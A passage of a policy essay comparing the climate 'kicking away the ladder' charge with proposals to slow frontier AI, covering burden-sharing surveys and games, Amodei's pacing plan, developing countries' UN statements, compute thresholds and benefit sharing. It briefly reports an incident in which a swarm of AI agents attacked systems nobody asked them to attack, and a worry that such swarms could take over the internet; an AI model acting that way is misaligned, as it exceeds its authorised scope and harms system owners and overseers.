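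Carlsson and colleagues showed people the cost shares before they chose, so it is unclear whether respondents sincerely thought the cheap rule fair or simply wanted it. Respondents in both countries ranked payment by income second, which offers one basis for a compromise. Negotiators also share some common ground. Carlsson and colleagues cite a simple money-sharing game, run by Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues, in which climate negotiators disliked unequal outcomes, with no significant difference between regions.

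### Who gets credit for good motives

The 2004 survey is one of the few studies to measure suspected motives directly, because respondents were also asked why they thought each party backed its favourite rule. They could cite self-interest, fairness, pressure from industry or environmental groups, or a wish to help the talks along. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier paper on the same survey by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, reports that respondents saw self-interest behind the positions of the United States, Russia, and the G77 and China. They thought the EU was acting largely out of fairness and a wish to make agreement easier.

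The EU's favourite rule was the one that would have cost it least. Respondents also thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries until they reached a certain income, but this would have cost the EU much less than the United States or Russia. A party can apparently gain a reputation for fairness at little expense when a generous-sounding rule happens to suit its interests.

The EU may owe part of its good reputation to the respondents who lived there. They made up about 36% of the sample, compared with 4% for the United States (roughly ten people) and 1% for Russia (roughly two). The later paper by Lange and colleagues found that people attributed kinder motives to their own region, and to any region that backed the rule they personally preferred. This bias would make the ladder-kicking charge hard to settle by argument. A rich country's officials will tend to believe their proposal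 is fair, and an Indian official who prefers another rule will tend to see it as self-interested, even if both have read the same figures.

### Games with rich and poor players

In a laboratory, experimenters can use real stakes and give everyone the same rules. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard game in 2008. Six students each get €40, and in each of ten rounds they may put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They keep the rest if the account reaches €120. If it falls short, a random draw decides whether everyone loses what they have left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

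Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added inequality in 2011, with 240 students in Germany and a 50% risk. In half of the groups, the computer made the first three rounds' decisions so that three players paid €4 each round and three paid nothing. This left the players who had paid "poor", with €28 each, and the others "rich", with €40 each. The group still needed €84. For everyone to pay €20 in total, each rich player had to pay €20 more and each poor player €8 more.

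Two of ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of ten groups in which everyone started out the same. Other groups could twice make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay in later rounds. Of these, six of ten unequal groups and seven of ten equal groups succeeded. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich began paying more early on and had made up most of the difference by the end. When the rich held back, the poor rarely covered the shortfall.

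This result gives only weak support to the view that rich countries should move first. With ten groups in each version, a difference between five successes and two could easily be chance. The experiment also did not randomly assign which rich players would be generous, so groups whose rich members paid early may have been more cooperative in other ways and might have succeeded anyway.

Related experiments suggest when early payment is more likely to work. In another 2011 game, Milinski, Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke found that rich players made up for what poor players did not pay if the group also had to meet a target halfway through. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) found that groups did worse when the poor players faced the greater risk of loss, as poor countries do with climate change. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) made the target uncertain, and cooperation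 largely collapsed because no player could see that their own contribution would make the difference.

Students in a game see every payment within seconds and finish within an hour or so. Unlike governments, they have no voters to answer to, no steel industry to protect and no history of colonial rule between them. A rich player also cannot promise money for 2035 and then lose an election, so Tavoni's result is better evidence about early payments than about early promises. The UNFCCC's donors mostly made promises, and they met the largest one late.

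### Whether voters in rich countries would pay

Payment also requires support at home. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary climate agreements whose terms varied at random. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on those that missed their targets. They also preferred dividing the cost among countries by income or emissions to having only rich countries pay. Kyoto thus resembled one of the less popular designs, and the Senate's objection to it was probably more than a pretext for protecting the coal industry.

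Sharing decisions with the recipients may also help. In a similar experiment on climate aid in Germany and the United States, Robert Gampfer and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to pay if donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money. Donors to the ozone fund may therefore have found its equal votes easier to defend at home than they had feared.

More recent surveys find surprisingly high support for large transfers. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch reported on surveys of about 40,000 people in 20 countries and another 8,000 in the United States and four European countries. The smaller survey described a worldwide limit on emissions in which companies would buy permits and the proceeds would give every adult on Earth about $30 a month. Respondents learned that this would leave the average person in their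 country worse off, by some $85 a month in the United States. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it. A technique that lets people hide their individual answers gave similar results, so respondents were probably not just trying to look good.

This can be consistent with the finding that people like whatever rule is cheapest for their country. Carlsson and colleagues asked people to choose between rules, while Fabre and colleagues asked whether they would accept a particular one. Someone can prefer a cheaper rule and still vote for an expensive one if it is the only one on offer, though real negotiations usually include a cheaper option.

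Stated support also tends to shrink during a campaign. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a new climate law that had been ahead in the polls a few weeks earlier. The survey's scheme would cost an American household far more than that law would have cost a Swiss one, and no party or industry had yet campaigned against the scheme.

People may also be too pessimistic about each other. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots were willing. The survey did not ask about foreigners, but Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer (2019) told some Americans and Chinese that other countries were failing to keep their climate commitments. This hardly reduced support for the Paris Agreement in either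 country, so the public may forgive broken promises more readily than negotiators do.

### What follows for each version of the charge

The effect version of the charge is the easier one to address. In most of these studies, governments' positions follow their costs closely enough that changing who pays should change what they accept, as it seems to have done when China joined the ozone treaty. But how a treaty lightens the burden also matters, as Kyoto's open-ended exemption showed. Castro and Kammerer recommend clear criteria and rules for graduation instead of fixed lists. Governments would find these criteria and rules easiest to agree on before anyone can work out who will be affected, which is usually very early. None of the studies measured whether limits slowed growth, so they cannot show whether the effect version is true.

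There is much less evidence on the motive version of the charge. The voter surveys were mostly conducted in countries that would pay, but the suspicion is in the countries that would receive the money. No study reviewed here compares what a developing country's officials thought of the donors before and after the money arrived.

The EU's good reputation in 2004 is the best clue. By then the EU had ratified Kyoto and the United States had rejected it. Respondents may have given the EU credit for binding itself first, which would fit what happened in the games when rich players paid early. If so, the credit did not last. By 2026 developing countries were objecting to the EU's carbon border charge, and at Antalya one of them accused the EU of hypocrisy.

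## The charge against AI slowdowns, and how far the emissions comparison holds

The EU may have earned its good reputation in 2004 by binding itself before others did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried a similar approach on 12 September 2026, when he asked the AI industry to slow down and committed his company to the first part of the plan whether or not anyone followed.

### What Amodei proposed

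Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, so AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

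His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, so that others can check what it does.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

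Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and outsiders would verify that they had. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He adds that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage or "the United States' lead in AI", which may reassure the US government more than Pakistan's.

In June, Amodei (2026) had described a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to countries outside. They would keep making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay out, until ideally the whole world belonged. Coordination within the coalition could also help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, for example through common rules for approving new medicines. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*,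 Ryan (2026) complains that the essay mentions the developing world only at this point, and as a recipient.

In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

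Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down and also wants to keep chips from some countries. Only the chip restrictions look much like kicking away the ladder, but a foreign minister who hears both proposals from the same person could understandably treat them as one.

### What governments answered

In 2023, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan predicted that countries left out of decisions about AI's gravest risks would grow suspicious of those decisions. At the time, most work on the subject dealt with the United States, China and Europe. By September 2026, other governments were at least discussing AI. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised it at that month's United Nations meetings, compared with five in 2022.

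Pakistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh mostly fear exclusion. Ishaq Dar's warning about gatekeeping came in a speech that otherwise favoured limits on AI. Geo News reports that Dar called for regulation and wanted humans to control the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. Dar also described AI as a force multiplier that was opening a new chapter of warfare, so Pakistan, which has fought several wars with India, has its security to worry about as well as lost income.

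Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the General Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. She also supported a proposed fund to help countries build their own capacity. At the Security Council, her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, made almost the same point about a divide and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Negotiators have heard these requests in climate talks since 1990.

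Nigeria and Argentina object to the emphasis on danger. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, read out a statement in which President Bola Tinubu said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Tinubu acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for medicine, schools and farms. In Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he also calls restoring trust in international institutions the session's "sacred duty", so he was not attacking international rules as such. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, does distrust rules, and argued that regulation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". That is close to the ladder-kicking charge, though Milei makes it against governments in general.

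Barbados, South Africa and Turkey want to help write the rules for AI. Mia Mottley of Barbados, who had called at Glasgow for a stricter limit on warming, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, thinks a United Nations convention on AI is overdue.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, took a position much like India's on emissions. He defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. A government that plans to build models has more to lose from a limit than one that only wants to use them.

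Of the governments in Jahangir and Hendrix's survey, only Pakistan's directly addressed the pace of frontier AI. No one they quote accuses anyone of wanting to keep poorer countries down. So governments have so far mainly made the effect version of the charge, and most have made it about access to AI in general.

The charge also fits the American government poorly, because it did not support a binding slowdown. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI at the Security Council, while China called for shared governance. President Donald Trump called worries about AI a "hoax", but the White House endorsed steps like Amodei's embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Rich governments proposed the limits in the climate talks, whereas the most prominent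 proposal for AI came from a company whose own government was among the sceptics.

Others doubt that the rest of the world will have much say. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Pakistani lawyer Nighat Dad, who has served on a United Nations panel on AI, says that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI down. Tony Oweke, who advised Kenya's mission to the United Nations, complains in the same article that technology companies ask the world's governments to act together on AI safety but have not taken a meaningful part in those governments' discussions of it.

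### What poorer countries could gain or lose

Dunya News also reports two estimates of what AI could do for poorer economies. The World Bank says developing countries could achieve a century of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions.

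These estimates are far apart. If development means income, a century of growth at 2% a year multiplies it by about seven. Achieving the same increase in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, more than twice China's rate during its boom. The IMF's figure amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Now suppose that a slowdown delays the gains by one year:

- **On the IMF's estimate**, Sub-Saharan Africa would be about 0.4% poorer than otherwise in each of the ten years. This adds up to some 4% of one year's income, or about $80 billion.
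- **On the World Bank's**, a country that starts a year late, and grows by 2% while it waits, would have about a sixth less income than otherwise in every later year of the boom.

The effect version of the charge is therefore more serious the more powerful AI turns out to be. Backers of a slowdown cannot easily answer it by assuming that AI's effects will be modest. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate growth. If he is right, delay would do great harm, most of all to people who are ill and poor now.

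But the conditions attached to both estimates matter as much as the numbers. Roughly 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and fewer than half of Africans use the internet. Slowing frontier AI development in California does not slow the building of power lines in Malawi. If a lack of power lines is holding Malawi back, a year's delay in frontier AI development could do it very little harm.

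Developing AI at full speed would not close the divide either. In a 2025 working paper for the IMF, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues modelled how AI's effects depend on a country's industries, its preparedness, and its access to data and technology. They found that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones, and that better preparedness and access would probably not make up the whole difference. Dar fears that a badly designed slowdown would widen existing divides, but one should compare it with a race that would widen them too.

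Some economists think AI may do poorer countries more harm than good. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that automation threatens to reverse what developing countries gained from half a century of trade. These countries have grown by using cheap labour to produce exports, first clothes and electronics, later software and telephone support. India's information technology companies employ more than five million people. If machines can do that work for less than Indian programmers are paid, low wages will no longer attract customers. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a tendency and do not say how quickly it would take effect. On their view, though, AI itself takes the ladder away, and a slowdown would give countries time to find another way to grow.

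Amodei's own remedies for job losses show why those losses are worse for poor countries. In June he suggested long-term income support, financed by taxes on the companies that profit or on capital gains. The Philippines, where call centres and back offices employ well over a million people, mostly cannot tax Anthropic as the United States can.

### Users and builders

António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, compared the debate over AI with the one over climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice in both. The comparison is reasonable when it comes to who should have a voice, but limits on AI and limits on emissions fall on different people.

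A cap on emissions covers every power station and cement kiln, including those in Malawi, whereas a limit on frontier AI covers only the companies that train the largest models. Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing, for example, applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Few developing countries besides China have a company close to such a threshold. By late 2025 India's government had gathered about 38,000 advanced chips for the country's researchers and start-ups to share, while one American company had some 200,000 at a single site in Memphis.

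For most poorer countries, then, the loss is later access to better models. Slower progress might even narrow the gap between them and the leaders. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and hospitals in Malawi use models two years behind the best, which puts them 20 points behind. If progress slows to 5 points a year and the delay stays at two years, the gap shrinks to 10 points. The hospitals have worse models than they would have had, but so does everybody else, and military power and competition in trade depend on the gap.

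This reasoning assumes the delay stays at two years. Restrictions on chips or on the use of models would lengthen it, which is what Dar warned about.

Poorer countries have already had some experience of this. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's government issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, none of them poor, could buy advanced American AI chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, faced caps. The group under the strictest limits consisted largely of countries under American arms embargoes, which put the Democratic Republic of the Congo alongside China and Russia. Trump's government withdrew the rule in May, before its main limits took effect, but kept the controls aimed at China.

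That rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most advanced AI in friendly hands. It would not have slowed the American companies. Governments can clearly shut poorer countries out while frontier development continues at the same pace, and companies could slow that development without excluding anyone.

### What the leaders owe for the past

The ladder-kicking charge starts from the claim that rich countries developed by the means they now want to limit. This is true of coal but not yet of AI, since the United States had been the world's largest economy for more than a century when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Poorer countries fear instead that the leading countries are about to advance much further through AI and will then block others from following.

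The leaders in AI also haven't used up anything like a carbon budget. India is just as free to train a model after an American company trained one in 2023. Chips are scarce in any given year, and rich companies outbid everyone else for them, but factories make more the next year.

Some people see a past wrong in the materials that went into AI. They point to data, labour and minerals:

- Companies trained their models on text and pictures from all over the world, usually without asking or paying the people who made them.
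- *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.
- Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries and electronics. At the General Assembly, Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to such minerals. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, used Africa's minerals to argue for processing more of them on the continent.

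These are fair complaints, but they differ from the complaint about carbon. Someone who trains a model on a Nigerian novel without paying has taken something, yet a Nigerian company can still use the novel. Cobalt does leave the country, but a buyer pays for it, so the argument is over the price and who does the processing. All three complaints support a claim to better pay or a share of the profits. They do not show that the leaders have already taken more than their share of a fixed total, the claim that gives India's climate argument its force.

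AI companies also add a little to the carbon debt. The International Energy Agency estimated that emissions from data centres' electricity use were about 180 million tonnes in 2024, roughly half a percent of the world's fossil emissions.

A better argument starts with present risk. If frontier models are as dangerous as Amodei thinks, a few companies are exposing eight billion people to a danger that most of them never accepted. Ryan notes that developing countries are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure is poorly defended against cyberattack, and their economies often depend on a few digital platforms. Responsibility is also far more concentrated than for climate change. The United States has emitted about a quarter of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, whereas companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier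 models.

This makes Ryan's exposed countries like the small islands in the climate talks. They did little to create the danger, they would struggle to cope with it, and a strict limit might protect them. It also means that the same facts support both a slowdown and compensation, so an AI company can hardly use the danger to justify a limit and then deny owing anything for having created it.

### Why a small exemption can be dangerous

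Exempting the poorest countries from Kyoto's emissions limits did almost no harm, because they emit so little. An AI agreement could not exempt countries as safely.

Small risks of an AI disaster add up, as emissions do, so this can't be explained by saying that only emissions add up. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% risk of causing a disaster in a given year. Together they run a risk of about 10%. If nine of them adopt safeguards that cut their risk to 0.1% each, the total falls to about 2%, and the developer who stayed out accounts for roughly half of what remains. The proportions would be the same if nine of ten equal emitters cut their emissions by 90%.

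A country's emissions are roughly proportional to its industry, so a small economy does little damage, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it belongs to a small company in a small country. According to The News International, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that no country can contain this danger alone. Emissions also do their damage gradually, so governments have decades to notice that an exemption was too generous, whereas they might have only days to respond to a runaway swarm of agents.

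Exemptions would also attract business. When Europe limits emissions from its steelworks, some production moves to countries without limits, but the EU can charge for the carbon when the steel is imported. If a company trains a model in an exempt country, customers elsewhere can use it over the internet, so no goods pass through customs, where a similar charge could be collected.

The danger is smaller than this suggests, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and vast numbers of chips. Malawi would not produce one even if it were exempt, but Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might, since both have money, energy and plans for enormous data centres. Both also counted as developing countries under Kyoto. The cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so a few years from now hundreds of companies may be able to build a model that only three can build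 today.

In the climate talks, poorer countries could ask for lighter duties and correctly point out that their own emissions hardly mattered. For AI, they can ask for money, time to build their institutions, or a share in decisions, but they have a much weaker case for an exemption from safety rules on the most dangerous systems. Some civil society groups already call for differentiated responsibilities in AI. Any such scheme would have to give more weight to how dangerous a model is than to how rich its country is.

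In return, poorer countries may gain some leverage, because once a country can host a large data centre, every other country needs its cooperation. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argued that India, Singapore and coalitions of developing countries could therefore have considerable influence on how governments deal with AI's worst risks.

### Older models as a substitute

The third step of the charge, that poorer countries have no equally good way to develop, became weaker for electricity as solar panels became cheap. The nearest substitute for frontier AI is the AI that already exists.

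Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish the *weights* of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run, adapt and keep these models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average. A slowdown would not take existing open models away, and a ministry in Bangladesh could spend years usefully adapting them to local languages, clinics and farms. China would be supplying Pakistan with the substitute, as it did with solar panels.

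An older model is a worse substitute when the aim is to discover something new. If better models would find a malaria vaccine that works well, delaying them would lead to deaths in countries that had no part in the decision. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. Still, a discovery does not reach the poor automatically. Effective HIV treatment became available in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the some four million people who needed it in Sub-Saharan Africa were getting it, mainly because of its price. Two years of slower research would be a serious loss, but lack of access has delayed treatment in Africa for longer than that.

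A treaty that slows training might well restrict open models too. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the model's safeguards, so a government worried about misuse has a good reason to restrict the publication of powerful models. But access to open models is much of what makes a slowdown tolerable to poorer countries. A rule about publishing weights may therefore matter more to them than any rule about how fast OpenAI or Anthropic may develop new models.

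Older models are also a poor defence against newer ones. Dar warned about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. A bank in Lagos using last year's model is at a disadvantage against an attacker using this year's. A slowdown helps the bank if it also slows attackers, but not if rich countries keep the best defensive models for themselves and attackers obtain them anyway.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

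Germany had to burn less coal to meet its Kyoto target, and American senators rejected the treaty because they expected it to help their country's competitors. A common limit on the pace of AI, by contrast, can protect whoever is ahead.

Suppose that a challenger is 10 points behind the leader and improves by 12 points a year, while the leader improves by 10:

- with no limit, the challenger catches up in five years
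- if both go at half speed, it takes ten years
- if only the leader goes at half speed, it takes less than a year and a half

The rule that treats everyone the same doubles how long the leader stays ahead. Developing countries objected similarly to a single date for net zero, which would have let the largest emitters keep the largest share of the remaining carbon budget. For AI, the main challenger is China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. India would have even more reason to object to such terms, because it is further behind and wants to build its own models.

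Amodei's promise that the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead is therefore probably accurate, but it also makes his proposal look self-serving. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. In September the company bound itself to let evaluators in, but not to slow down. In November Amodei announced initial voluntary steps towards all of his proposed law, including its speed limits, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can judge this better once the evaluators have worked for a while.

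Amodei, the most prominent backer of a slowdown, makes the lead sound very valuable in his own forecasts. In June he compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He was arguing that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies, but a government in Islamabad or Kinshasa could also conclude that a three-year delay would leave it defenceless. That would worry it much more than losing a few tenths of a percent of income.

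### Which steps hold

The charge is strongest when a slowdown is combined with restrictions on who may have chips and models. The table compares the two cases to a limit on emissions.

| Step | Emissions limit | Slower frontier only | Slower frontier with restricted supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The leaders rose by this means | true | not yet | not yet |
| 2. The rule limits everyone | true unless some are exempt | limits a few builders | limits users as well |
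| 3. Poorer countries have no equal alternative | still true for steel and cement | mostly false while open models spread | often true |
| 4. The backers know or want this | little direct evidence | they expect to keep their lead | they want to exclude adversaries |

The first step is clearly weaker for AI than for emissions, so poorer countries lose their best moral argument, that the rich have already used up more than their share. The second and third steps are also weaker as long as a slowdown applies only to the largest new models, but supply restrictions strengthen both again.

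The fourth step, which alleges bad motives, is stronger against AI slowdowns than against emissions limits. Cutting emissions normally costs a rich country money, so the charge has to explain why it would pay to hold others back. A company that slows down together with all its competitors may lose little and keep its position. Critics of emissions limits have also had to infer a wish to exclude, while Amodei states one openly, though against authoritarian adversaries and not against the poor.

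That distinction is of limited comfort to Pakistan. According to Geo News, the country is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated. Pakistan cannot know whether a coalition of democracies would treat it as a partner, an adversary, or a place through which chips might leak to China.

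## What differentiated duties and compensation could look like for AI

Groups from the Global South have already called explicitly for the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to be applied to AI. Two networks of civil society organisations urged the United Nations to do this on 3 July 2026, three days before it opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists this among five demands from the Forum and its partner, the Global South Alliance. The networks have 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE, a civil society project on internet governance.

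CIPESA (2026), an African research group in the Alliance, published the full text. The networks argue that rules on trade, tax and patents move wealth from South to North, and that other countries should compensate for this by paying for locally led AI in the South. They also want a global public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that none could afford alone.

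They ask for help but not for lighter duties. They are stricter on limits than most governments, since they want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using spyware, autonomous weapons and other systems that endanger human rights. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), submitted two months earlier, rejected voluntary safety promises and called differentiated responsibilities a "ground norm" for AI. It based them partly on the harm that the digital economy has done to the South. Governments at Rio set out two grounds for differentiated responsibilities, having caused the problem and being able to pay. The harm argument rests on the first, which is probably the weaker one for AI.

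The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries' governments, made a similar case at the meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for an equal voice, compulsory technology transfer, open-source AI and a global fund. It adds that access to AI without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

These organisations want fairer cooperation whatever the pace of AI development. None of them offers to accept slower development in return, or asks for payment if others impose it. The Forum complains that people treat AI as a "means of implementation", the climate negotiators' phrase for money and technology, which suggests that money alone would not satisfy it. Anyone who wants a bargain over a slowdown has to assemble it from other people's proposals.

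### Limits on the training run

Kyoto's negotiators needed a list of countries, but an AI limit can instead apply to any training run above a certain size, wherever it takes place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. They want a halt that could last for decades.

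The proposal would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

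*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and laws, which set very different thresholds. The table converts some of these thresholds into the time 16 H100s would need to reach them, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Operations | What happens above this threshold | Time for 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | regulation starts in the strictest treaty proposal | 2 days |
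| 10²² | monitoring starts in Scher and colleagues' draft | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | the ban starts in the same draft | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | the EU's strictest rules for general AI models apply | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ | developers had to report to President Biden's government | 500 years |

Such a limit answers the effect version of the charge for most countries. It hardly affects Malawi, for example, where nobody is close to training a model that would take 16 chips five years. It also makes graduation automatic, because a country takes on the heavier duty as soon as one of its companies plans a large training run, without any argument about whether the country is now rich.

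The limit would constrain India immediately. If the 38,000 chips its government has gathered were all as fast as an H100, together they could reach the proposed ceiling in less than a day. Indian researchers would therefore have to use them to train smaller models or run existing ones.

Those existing models are themselves a grievance, because developers that exceeded the limit before the treaty could keep what they built. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft would permit, and its owners could go on using it. India has always refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because of a similar arrangement, which let five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs. The complaint is milder for DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, than for the best American models, which are not available in that way.

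The ceiling would also have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to Scher and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, matching a model at today's ceiling would take about 240 times less computing after five years, or roughly a week on 16 chips. A Kenyan university that the limit doesn't affect now might come under it before today's students finish their doctorates. To avoid having to lower the ceiling this way, the draft would also ban some research into better methods, and the ban would apply equally in Nairobi, Bangalore and San Francisco.

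A country could refuse to join, but members would then deny it AI chips and might impose sanctions or go further. These penalties would not reassure a government that suspects the motive behind the limit.

### Exempting uses instead of countries

Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

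An exempt country with enough money might need less time than that. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that one company built a frontier AI data centre in about four months, and that the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take a year. Finke expects the leading countries to want to leave the agreement if an outsider starts building such a data centre. An exemption for Saudi Arabia could therefore end the agreement for everybody, including poorer countries that had hoped it would protect them. Kyoto could survive its exemptions for years because no single power station could do that much harm.

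Extra time is much less risky when it applies to supporting duties. A country with few chips could have several years to register them, train inspectors and set up an office that can test models. This would resemble the leeway that developing countries have in reporting their emissions under the Paris Agreement. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional AI safety institutes, which would test models for countries that cannot yet do so themselves.

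An agreement might also exempt some uses. Scher and colleagues would allow AI that does one safe job, such as driving a car. The exemption could extend to models that forecast harvests or read X-rays, even if they exceed the ceiling. Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions suggests the same approach, since it protects what people need most, whatever country they live in. But a model for designing vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Somebody has to decide which uses are safe, and a government that distrusts the limit will want to know who makes that decision.

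### Sharing the benefits

A poorer country may accept a limit more readily if it gets something of equal value to what it gives up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the options by what countries would share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or the income from AI.

The most important resource is computing power. Training one large model can cost $300–400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing in poorer countries. Most public facilities, such as those in the United States, Europe and Japan, mainly serve domestic researchers. A slowdown could make sharing cheaper, because companies that train fewer large models need fewer chips for training, though they might prefer to rent the spare ones to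 paying customers. Chips are also of little use without electricity and skilled people. Dennis and colleagues cite one count in which only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

Access means letting people use models they did not build. In January 2025, a standard subscription to ChatGPT cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. AI companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, or governments could subsidise the price. Dennis and colleagues accept that these measures may prove unnecessary, because prices are falling quickly and many good models are free to download. During a slowdown, access to the best existing model would keep its value for longer, since better ones would arrive later.

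Income is the most flexible thing to share, because a country can spend it on whatever it lacks, such as power lines. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A newer idea is for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. As compensation for a slowdown, the Windfall Clause has a timing problem. The slowdown would also postpone the profits, so poorer countries would bear the delay first and receive the money later, if at all.

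Dennis and colleagues also discuss the dangers of sharing. Limiting misuse can make countries more dependent on the provider. If a company publishes a model's weights, a ministry in Dhaka can keep the model permanently, but terrorists can too. If the company offers access only over the internet, it can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, but it can also cut off Bangladesh. In early 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Iran, Syria or Venezuela, among other countries. Even chips on a country's own soil may not be secure, because engineers are studying ways to build in controls that would show what the chips are doing or stop them from doing it. Whoever holds those controls would have power over the chips' owner.

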